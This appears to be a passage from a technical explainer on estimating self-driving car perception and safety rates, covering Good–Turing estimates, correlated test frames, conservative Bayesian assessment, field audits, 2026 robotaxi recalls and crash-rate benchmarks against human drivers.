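An analyst can get $u$ for a known gap, such as unlit roads, from maps and traffic counts. For conditions that nobody has listed, the analyst can use the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The analyst sorts $n$ independent encounters into conditions and counts the conditions that appear exactly once, $N_1$. The estimated share of the population in conditions that have not appeared is $N_1/n$. If 50 conditions appear exactly once among 100,000 encounters, about 0.05% of future encounters should involve a condition that has not appeared.

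The estimate works because being absent and appearing once are nearly the same event for a rare condition. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an encounter involves condition $i$. The expected unseen share and the expected value of the estimate are

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is close to 1 when the condition is rare.

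Here $p_i$ is the probability of meeting the condition under the developers' collection method. If they record only on lit streets, $N_1/n$ estimates how much would be new in further recordings from lit streets. As the cars repeat their routes, fewer conditions remain that have appeared only once, so the estimate approaches zero, although 5% of the target population is still on unlit roads at night. The estimate therefore can't replace $u$, which measures what the collection method excludes.

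Counting frames instead of encounters also makes the estimate unreliable. A fallen tree that stays in view for 49 frames is counted 49 times, so it never counts as a condition seen once. The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. It is zero if the analyst distinguishes only day from night, and 100% if every image is treated as its own condition.

### Koopman's heavy tail

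Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that rare conditions may be too numerous for developers to find and fix one at a time. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, which he equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

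| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in the test | Nearly always all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The right-hand column describes a *heavy tail*, a large number of events that each add a negligible amount of risk but together account for much of it. A billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs make the car in that column about 1% safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety.

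Heavy tails make the car harder to repair, but they don't make its safety harder to measure. Both cars meet about a thousand surprises in the test, so random miles give the overall rate equally well for both. The Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven, can distinguish the two cases. With many kinds of surprise, about 990 appear exactly once in the billion miles. The estimate is therefore one surprise of an unseen kind every 1.01 million miles, which is exactly the rate that remains after the repairs. With 100 kinds, almost none appears only once. A team that keeps meeting new kinds of surprise should therefore expect little from fixing them individually.

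Koopman's figures are illustrative, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The argument also assumes that each repair removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it, but a repair may remove others too. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. More pictures of yellow clothing might have improved detection of people in both raincoats and safety vests. But he also points to robotaxis that did not learn to stop for school buses even after retraining.

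Many of his surprises are new combinations of ordinary things, which makes them hard to list in advance. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may cross, but a person holding a similar sign on a loose pole may be a construction worker, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. A data set can contain many people, poles and stop signs without including that scene.

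Koopman proposes that a car request help from a remote human assistant when it detects conditions it can't handle. This would reduce the bound's $r$, the failure rate in conditions that the sample missed. But he acknowledges that neural networks tend to be overconfident in such conditions and that the assistant needs time to understand the scene, so a team can't assume a low $r$ just because it has hired assistants.

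### From 1,479 frames to 95

Even with a few failures to count, a bound can be too low if the analyst treats neighbouring frames as independent. An early safety case shows how much this can matter. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out to connect a detector's test results to a limit on crashes. They tested the detector, which finds cars in laser-scanner data, on KITTI, a driving data set from the Karlsruhe area that they describe as covering clear summer days.

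They considered a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. From simulation and simple physics, they calculated that a crash requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 of up to 55 frames. In 1,479 uncrowded KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2%. They calculated the 99% margin as 2.576 binomial standard errors:

$$2.576\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{1479}} = 0.015$$

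That gives an upper bound of 0.067. The formula assumes that the frames are independent, and Salay and colleagues add that they must be a representative sample.

Consecutive frames are rarely independent. Berk and colleagues explain that a low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects poorly can cause errors in many measurement cycles in a row. If any two frames in a clip of $m$ frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by the *design effect*:

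$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Salay and colleagues do not report how their frames divide into clips. Suppose, for illustration, that the frames came from 30 clips of about 49 frames each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each clip.

| | Independent frames | 30 clips with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 15.5 |
| Effective number of frames | 1,479 | 95 |
| Standard error | 0.006 | 0.023 |
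| 99% margin | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| Upper bound | 0.067 | 0.11 |

With so few effective frames, the formula's bell-curve approximation is too optimistic. An exact binomial calculation for 5 misses in 95 gives about 0.14.

A clip of any length is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent frames, or 3.3 in this example, so recording more clips would increase the effective sample size, but a higher frame rate would hardly help. In this respect, correlation is less harmful than selection bias, under which the effective sample size stops growing no matter how many clips are recorded.

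The higher bound has a large effect on the safety case. Salay and colleagues used a binomial formula to convert the bound on the probability of a miss in one frame into the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. For uncrowded scenes, a bound of 0.067 gives about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 frames and a bound of 0.110, which gives about 1 in 490. Combining the two, they calculated that dangerous sequences would occur in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car. With a bound of 0.11 for uncrowded scenes as well, the limit would be about 1 in 480.

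The conversion again assumes independence, and here the assumption can cause a larger error. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, all the misses come from cars that the detector never detects. The probability of at least 14 misses is then 5.2%, about 4,500 times their figure for uncrowded scenes. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, which would require testers to sample cars as well as frames.

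Neither calculation covers rain, snow or darkness, because KITTI, as described, contains none. For a car that will drive in those conditions, their share of the target population belongs in $u$.

### A certificate with an assumption nobody could check

In factory inspection, software often sharpens or smooths a microscope image before a detector looks for defects. The processing can hide a real defect or trigger a false detection. In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) certify a procedure that chooses between the raw image, five processed versions and human review. The certificate requires two rates to each be at most 15%. The first is the share of defective images accepted without review in which the detector finds less than a quarter of the defect's pixels. The second is the share of all accepted images in which the detector marks too much clean area as defective.

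In this study, the models are trained and the acceptance threshold is set before failures are counted on held-out images. Each failure rate gets an exact 95% upper confidence bound. Even with no failures, a bound of 15% requires at least 19 images. A second data set had only 13 defective images available for certification, so its bound could not have been lower than 20.6%.

The full procedure passed in only one of five training runs. In that run, the detector missed too much of the defect in 14 of 158 images, which gives an upper bound of 13.5% on that failure rate. It marked too much clean area in 12 of 169, which gives a bound of 11.3%. Yang and Wang warn against running five versions and deploying whichever passes, because each version has a 10% risk of a false certificate and those risks could add up to 50%.

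Yang and Wang also acknowledge that they could not check whether the images are independent, as their bounds assume, because the public data do not identify the wafer, production lot or specimen behind each image. Images from one wafer may share the same defects and lighting. If that similarity halved the effective sample, 7 failures in 79 would give a bound of 16.0%, and the procedure would fail. They recommend reserving whole wafers or lots for certification in future studies.

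They had excluded three classes of defect from training and certification. When they applied the procedures to 67 images of these defects, the detector missed too much of the defect in 81% to 90% of the accepted images. In a separate test on familiar defects, the certified run failed in this way at a rate of 11.3%. Assuming a failure rate of 81% on the excluded classes, the overall rate would exceed the 15% limit if those classes made up slightly more than 5% of accepted defective images. The failure rates on the excluded classes are close to the rate that the worst-case bound assumes for missing conditions.

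### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior, which is hard to justify for failure rates that nobody has measured. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a component meets its engineering target. Many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test, and the assessor reports that confidence.

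Let $a$ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the larger rate that the safety claim allows. After $n$ independent decisions without a failure, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. Either the component fails at rate $\varepsilon$, the worst that still meets the target, or it fails at a rate just above $b$. The remaining confidence in the claim is

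$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

If $a$ is 50%, reaching 95% confidence takes about $2.9/(b-\varepsilon)$ decisions, almost the same as the rule of three when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $a$ is 90%, it takes about $0.75/(b-\varepsilon)$. The higher prior confidence replaces about three quarters of the testing, so the assessor needs good evidence for it.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how missing detail in operational records affects a safety assessment. Their example is a monitor that checks an automated car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a false negative). They use "fidelity" to mean whether the log identifies the type of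 each failure, not whether the driving resembled the target population.

Their four theorems give the least confidence an assessor can justify in each of four cases. The cases differ in two ways. The log either identifies each failure's type or only counts failures, and the assessor sets a minimum either for the total failure rate, because no real monitor is perfect, or for each type separately.

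In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions and wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim. If the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of decisions. The table shows how many further correct decisions would be needed to restore 95% confidence if the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions.

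| Log | Assessor's minimum | Further decisions without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Counts failures only | Either kind | About 9 billion |
| Identifies the type | One for each type, $10^{-15}$ | About 10 trillion |
| Identifies the type | One for the total only | No number is enough |

The last result follows from what the assessor left unspecified, absurd as it looks. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the total, the prior can still be one in which every good monitor produces only false negatives. Under that prior, a single false positive proves that the monitor is not a good one, and no later success can change that conclusion. Few people would hold this belief, and Salako and Muhammad do not recommend it. Setting even a tiny minimum for each type of error rules it out. By their theorem, raising that minimum a thousandfold would cut the 10 trillion by only a little more than half, so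 its exact value matters less than one might expect.

The assessor gets the most optimistic answer from the log that only counts failures, even with a worst-case method, because the method is conservative only with respect to the evidence supplied. If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad therefore advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination and taking the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

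The type is sometimes hard to identify. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. The theorems assume that this reconstruction is correct.

Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that outcomes are independent. They let the chance of a failure depend on the previous outcome, and let the assessor doubt independence. In their example, the engineering target is one failure in 10,000 decisions and the claim is at most one in 100. As the monitor keeps running without a failure, confidence in the claim rises at first, as it does under independence, but then falls and eventually approaches zero.

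Suppose a safety claim allows a monitor to fail on one decision in 10,000, but the monitor fails on 2% of decisions, in runs that average 1,000 failures and are separated by long stretches without any. It has about an 80% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a failure, whereas a monitor that meets the target exactly and whose failures are independent has a 37% chance. For 100,000 decisions, the chances are about 13% and 0.005% respectively. An assessor who began with some doubt about independence should therefore read a very long record without failures partly as a sign that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

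This model still assumes that the failure probabilities stay constant over time. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment, unless the assessor uses a version of the method that models the change.

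## Checking the estimate against the deployed system

Cars in service encounter the target population itself, so the company can compare its predicted miss rate with the detector's results on the road. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a broken component, such as a detector failing in low sun. It requires manufacturers to plan a field monitoring process before release and run it during operation, so that they find and act on hazardous scenarios they did not know about.

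### Shadow mode, incident reports and random audits

In *shadow mode*, a detector runs on live sensor data from a car on real streets while a person or an older version of the software drives. The detector's mistakes cannot hurt anyone, so a team can use shadow mode before release.

However, the images arrive without labels, so teams look for disagreements, such as moments when the driver braked for something that the detector didn't report. These comparisons can't reveal pedestrians that both sides missed. In the earlier example of a triggered recorder, the old version of the detector also missed two thirds of the pedestrians that the new version missed, so comparing the two versions would reveal only the remaining third. The driver also affects what the detector finds, because a person who slows down near a crowd gives the camera more time to find everyone than an automated car would if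 it kept its speed.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars under a *Standing General Order*. According to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo told the agency on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child that day near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. It filed the required report five days later.

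A report like this describes one event in detail but gives no rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) classes incident reporting as surveillance and treats studies that relate events to exposure as stronger evidence for comparisons. Crashes are also a weak signal of missed pedestrians, because most misses end harmlessly. Suppose one miss in 10,000 leads to a crash. A fleet with a million encounters and a miss rate of 1.90% would then have 1.9 crashes on average. Doubling the miss rate would raise the average to 3.8, but even at the original rate, the chance of four or more crashes is about one in eight.

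A *random audit* measures the miss rate directly. The cars save short clips at random times, and people label every pedestrian in them without seeing the detector's output. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour, 4,000 encounters take 400 hours of footage, or 24 minutes from each car in a fleet of a thousand. The standard error of a 1.90% miss rate would be about 0.2 percentage points if the encounters were independent.

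### Sampling error or distribution shift

Suppose the developers of the day-and-night detector released it with their uncorrected prediction of 1.18%. They audit 2,000 random daytime encounters and 2,000 random nighttime encounters just after launch, and do the same a year later. They estimate the share of encounters that happen at night from a larger set of random clips. For simplicity, the table leaves out random error.

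| | Prediction | Audit at launch | Audit a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters at night | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Miss rate by day | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate at night | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Overall miss rate | 1.18% | 1.90% | 3.20% |

The launch audit confirms both miss rates but finds five times as much night-time operation as the developers assumed. The prediction was therefore already 0.72 points too low at launch. The further rise of 1.30 points happened after launch, so it is due to distribution shift.

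To find out where a change came from, let $p_k$ and $e_k$ be the share and miss rate of category $k$ before the change, and $p'_k$ and $e'_k$ the values after it. Then

$$\text{change} = \underbrace{\sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,e_k}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p'_k\,(e'_k - e_k)}_{\text{different miss rates}}$$

During the year in service, the extra night driving added 0.10 × 9, or 0.90 points, perhaps because the company extended its hours. The higher miss rate at night added 0.20 × 2, or 0.40 points, perhaps because the lenses had aged. Reweighting would have been enough to predict the 0.90 points, but addressing the 0.40 points requires new recordings or new lenses. The team should first check that the night miss rate really rose, because with 2,000 night encounters in each audit, the difference between 10% and 12% is only about two standard errors.

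The launch audit can also show that the estimated rate within a category is wrong. If the developers had recorded only on lit streets, as in the earlier example, the audit would find a night miss rate of 20% instead of the estimated 10%.

Dates alone don't always show whether an error is old or new. If the test recordings were three years old at launch, conditions may have changed before the first audit. Traffic counts or weather records from the recording period can help show whether the test set resembled the streets even then. A seasonal difference can also look like a shift. A June audit will include fewer dark hours than the yearly average, so the team should compare it with a prediction for June rather than for the whole year.

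Software updates are another possible cause, since $e'_k$ may then belong to a different detector. If the team keeps the original version and runs it on the new clips, any change in its miss rate must come from the world, the sensors or chance. Running both versions on the same clips shows the effect of the update. A method such as CUBICS, which keeps a separate estimate for each situation, could incorporate the audit results as they arrive, provided the team doesn't pool results from before and after a shift.

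### Selection in field data

Field data come from the places a company has chosen to serve. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the total, and their city streets almost never have snow. Those miles are good evidence about driving in those places, but weak evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

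Cars in a city record far more data than anyone can label, so companies use triggers to choose what to upload. Some triggers depend on the system detecting something, such as a hard stop or a disagreement between two sensors. Suppose each car has one detector that uses a camera and another that uses a laser scanner, and the fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians.

| | Scanner finds the pedestrian | Scanner misses the pedestrian |
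|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the pedestrian | 95,575 | 2,525 |
| Camera misses the pedestrian | 1,425 | 475 |

The camera's true miss rate is 1,900 in 100,000, or 1.90%. A team that uses the scanner as its reference counts only 1,425 misses among the 97,000 pedestrians the scanner found, or 1.47%. The team has no record of the other 475 pedestrians the camera missed, because the scanner missed them too.

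Ecologists use *capture–recapture* to estimate how many animals escaped two rounds of trapping. The same method can estimate how many people both detectors missed. It multiplies the two disagreement counts and divides by the number of people both detectors found, which gives 2,525 × 1,425 / 95,575, or about 38. This is far below 475 because the method assumes that the detectors miss people independently, but dark clothing can be hard for a camera to pick out at night and can also reflect little of the scanner's light.

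A random audit with independent labels does not need that assumption. Among 4,000 random encounters, annotators could expect to find about 19 pedestrians whom both detectors missed, whereas the capture–recapture estimate implies one or two. The audit must contain only random clips, and the annotators must not see the detectors' boxes, because the boxes might lead them to overlook the same people.

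Annotators can label only what the car recorded. If a van hides someone from every sensor until the car has passed, the recording contains no sign of that person. A team could film some randomly chosen crossings from the roadside and match the footage to the car's logs. This would cost more per encounter, but a small sample could show whether such cases are common enough to matter.

### The 2026 robotaxi recalls

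A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle in the United States files a Part 573 report with NHTSA. The report has separate fields for the defect and its cause. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update. The company owns the cars, so no customer has to bring one to a garage.

In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways, and it filed the recall on 2 July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the roadworks.

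Waymo's "and/or" leaves open how much of the problem was a perception failure (not recognising a construction zone) and how much was a planning failure (giving it too little priority), and the company left the field for the cause blank. The remedy addressed both, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures so that cars could avoid them. The cars therefore encounter construction zones less often, so an audit could find fewer failures overall even if the detector were no better at recognising cones.

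The thirteen listed events happened on only three dates. If cars on the same date met the same roadworks, their failures were not independent, and the effective number of observations may be closer to three than thirteen.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, filed its recall of 105 vehicles on 16 July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car encountered a fire on 20 June. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and there were no cones to close it off. The car drove in, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which again covers both perception and the car's response, and it also left the cause blank.

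Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but regulators see more than one fleet. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry that the agency had documented multiple instances of robotaxis entering active emergency scenes (The Star, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). A condition that appears once in one company's data can recur across the industry, especially if the condition is defined broadly as "emergency scene" instead of "heavy smoke at a fire".

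In November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One followed eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company had stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It was still working on a software remedy.

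The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

| Recall | What the accounts say about perception | What they say about planning |
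|---|---|---|
| Waymo, June: construction zones | May fail to recognise the zone | May give priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Zoox, July: smoke | May not detect heavy smoke | May not respond to it |
| Waymo, November: closed lanes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Waymo, November: hand signals | Officer temporarily hidden | Car did not stay stopped |

A miss rate measured on single frames would not reveal the problem in the hand-signal case. A detector that reports nobody while the officer is hidden is arguably correct for that frame, but the car's tracking and planning systems still need to account for the officer detected earlier.

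In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox stated the cause, a perception failure: at very low speeds, the car might not detect someone lying on the ground right beside it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, which suggests a planning failure, although misreading the lights could have had the same result.

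None of the accounts attributes a failure to the company's training or test data. Heavy smoke and closed freeways are rare, so an unrepresentative sample could explain the failures, but a planner with the wrong priorities could fail in the same places even if the sample were perfect. An investigator could first check the car's log to see whether the software had detected the cones and the closed lane. If it had, the fault lies in planning. If it had not, the investigator could check how many similar closures the development data contained and how the detector performed on them. The evidence would support a sampling explanation only if the data contained too few such closures and the detector performed poorly on them.

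The school-bus recall also shows how hard it is to judge a fix from field reports. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* dates the start of a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to 6 November 2026. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said its fix was fully deployed. The fix clearly did not end the problem, but most incidents can fall after a fix even if the rate per bus has dropped. The period after the fix lasted almost a year, and Waymo drove roughly 90 million miles in its four older service areas in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with about 171 million in all the years before. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it.

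### Robotaxi and human crash rates

Companies also compare their robotaxis' crash rates with those of human drivers. Crash rates depend on the whole car in traffic, including its planning and the reactions of other drivers, so the comparison can't confirm a detector's miss rate. But like an estimate of the miss rate, it depends on weighting, because robotaxis and people drive on different streets at different hours.

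Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 2, or 3.4. If the fleet has 0.68 crashes per million miles, its rate is 72% lower than the unadjusted benchmark and 80% lower than the adjusted one. For a fleet that drove only in the suburbs, the adjustment would lower the benchmark to 2.

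Published studies adjust for different things. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises several of them:

- Kusano and colleagues corrected for vehicle type, road type and crashes that people don't report. Over 7.1 million Waymo miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.
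- Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis in San Francisco with Uber drivers there, who probably work on more similar streets and at more similar hours than the average driver.
- A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles used a benchmark for all drivers and another for recent cars with driver-assistance features. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than the first benchmark and 86% lower than the second. Bodily-injury claims were 92% and 90% lower.

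In the insurance study, changing the benchmark from all drivers to recent cars lowers the reduction in Waymo's injury claims from 92% to 90%. Waymo's claims therefore go from 8% of the benchmark to 10%, so the benchmark for recent cars must be about a fifth lower than the one for all drivers. When a reduction is already close to 100%, even a large change in the benchmark moves it by only a few percentage points.

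Waymo's own figures use a *dynamic benchmark*, which weights human crash rates to match where its cars drive. Waymo (2025) publishes the miles and benchmark crashes used to calculate it. The file covering driving from September 2020 to June 2025 uses a 2022 benchmark, so changes in human driving since then could make the comparison too favourable or too harsh.

The latest results cover the 271 million miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the other two columns can be estimated from these figures.

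| Crashes | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

The estimated reduction rests on about three serious crashes, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exact. One more such crash would lower the estimate to 93%. The rise from the 92% that Waymo reported at 170 million miles may therefore be due to chance.

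If the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the true reductions would be about 90% for serious crashes and 64% for all injury crashes. It would have to be nearly twenty times too high for Waymo's cars to have serious crashes as often as human drivers. Poorly adjusting the benchmark for place and time could therefore exaggerate the benefit considerably, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

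The results for a single city can be much less certain. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) reported a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 30% chance of having none. In the same update, Waymo also reported that its safety record held steady although its operating environment had changed substantially, with new airport service for example. That is encouraging, but the average could hold steady even if safety improved in some conditions and worsened in others.

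The average also combines different types of crash. Kusano and colleagues later divided the results for 56.7 million miles into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in robotaxi crashes with the mix in human drivers' crashes. This comparison needs no mileage benchmark, but it cannot show whether robotaxis crash less often overall.

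Critics accept that crashes per mile are a better measure than crash counts, but argue that the rate doesn't account for other differences. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* says that a valid comparison also depends on how analysts construct the benchmark, and on geography, operating conditions and the ODD. It cites RAVE, a checklist for such studies, which also includes road type among the factors to account for. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. In 2023, Waymo itself listed road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation as factors to account for when comparing automated systems.

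Weighting by location does not automatically adjust for weather. Suppose people do 2% of their driving in severe storms, where they crash at five times their usual rate, and a robotaxi service pauses in such storms. A benchmark that includes the storms is 8% too high for that service, and a reported 82% reduction in crashes should be about 81%. Several omissions of this size could add up, particularly for less severe crashes.

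Road type matters more for the 2026 recalls. Waymo says its human benchmarks cover surface streets, so they do not measure safety on freeways. The closed-lane incidents in October and November would not have changed the percentages in any case, because none ended in a crash.
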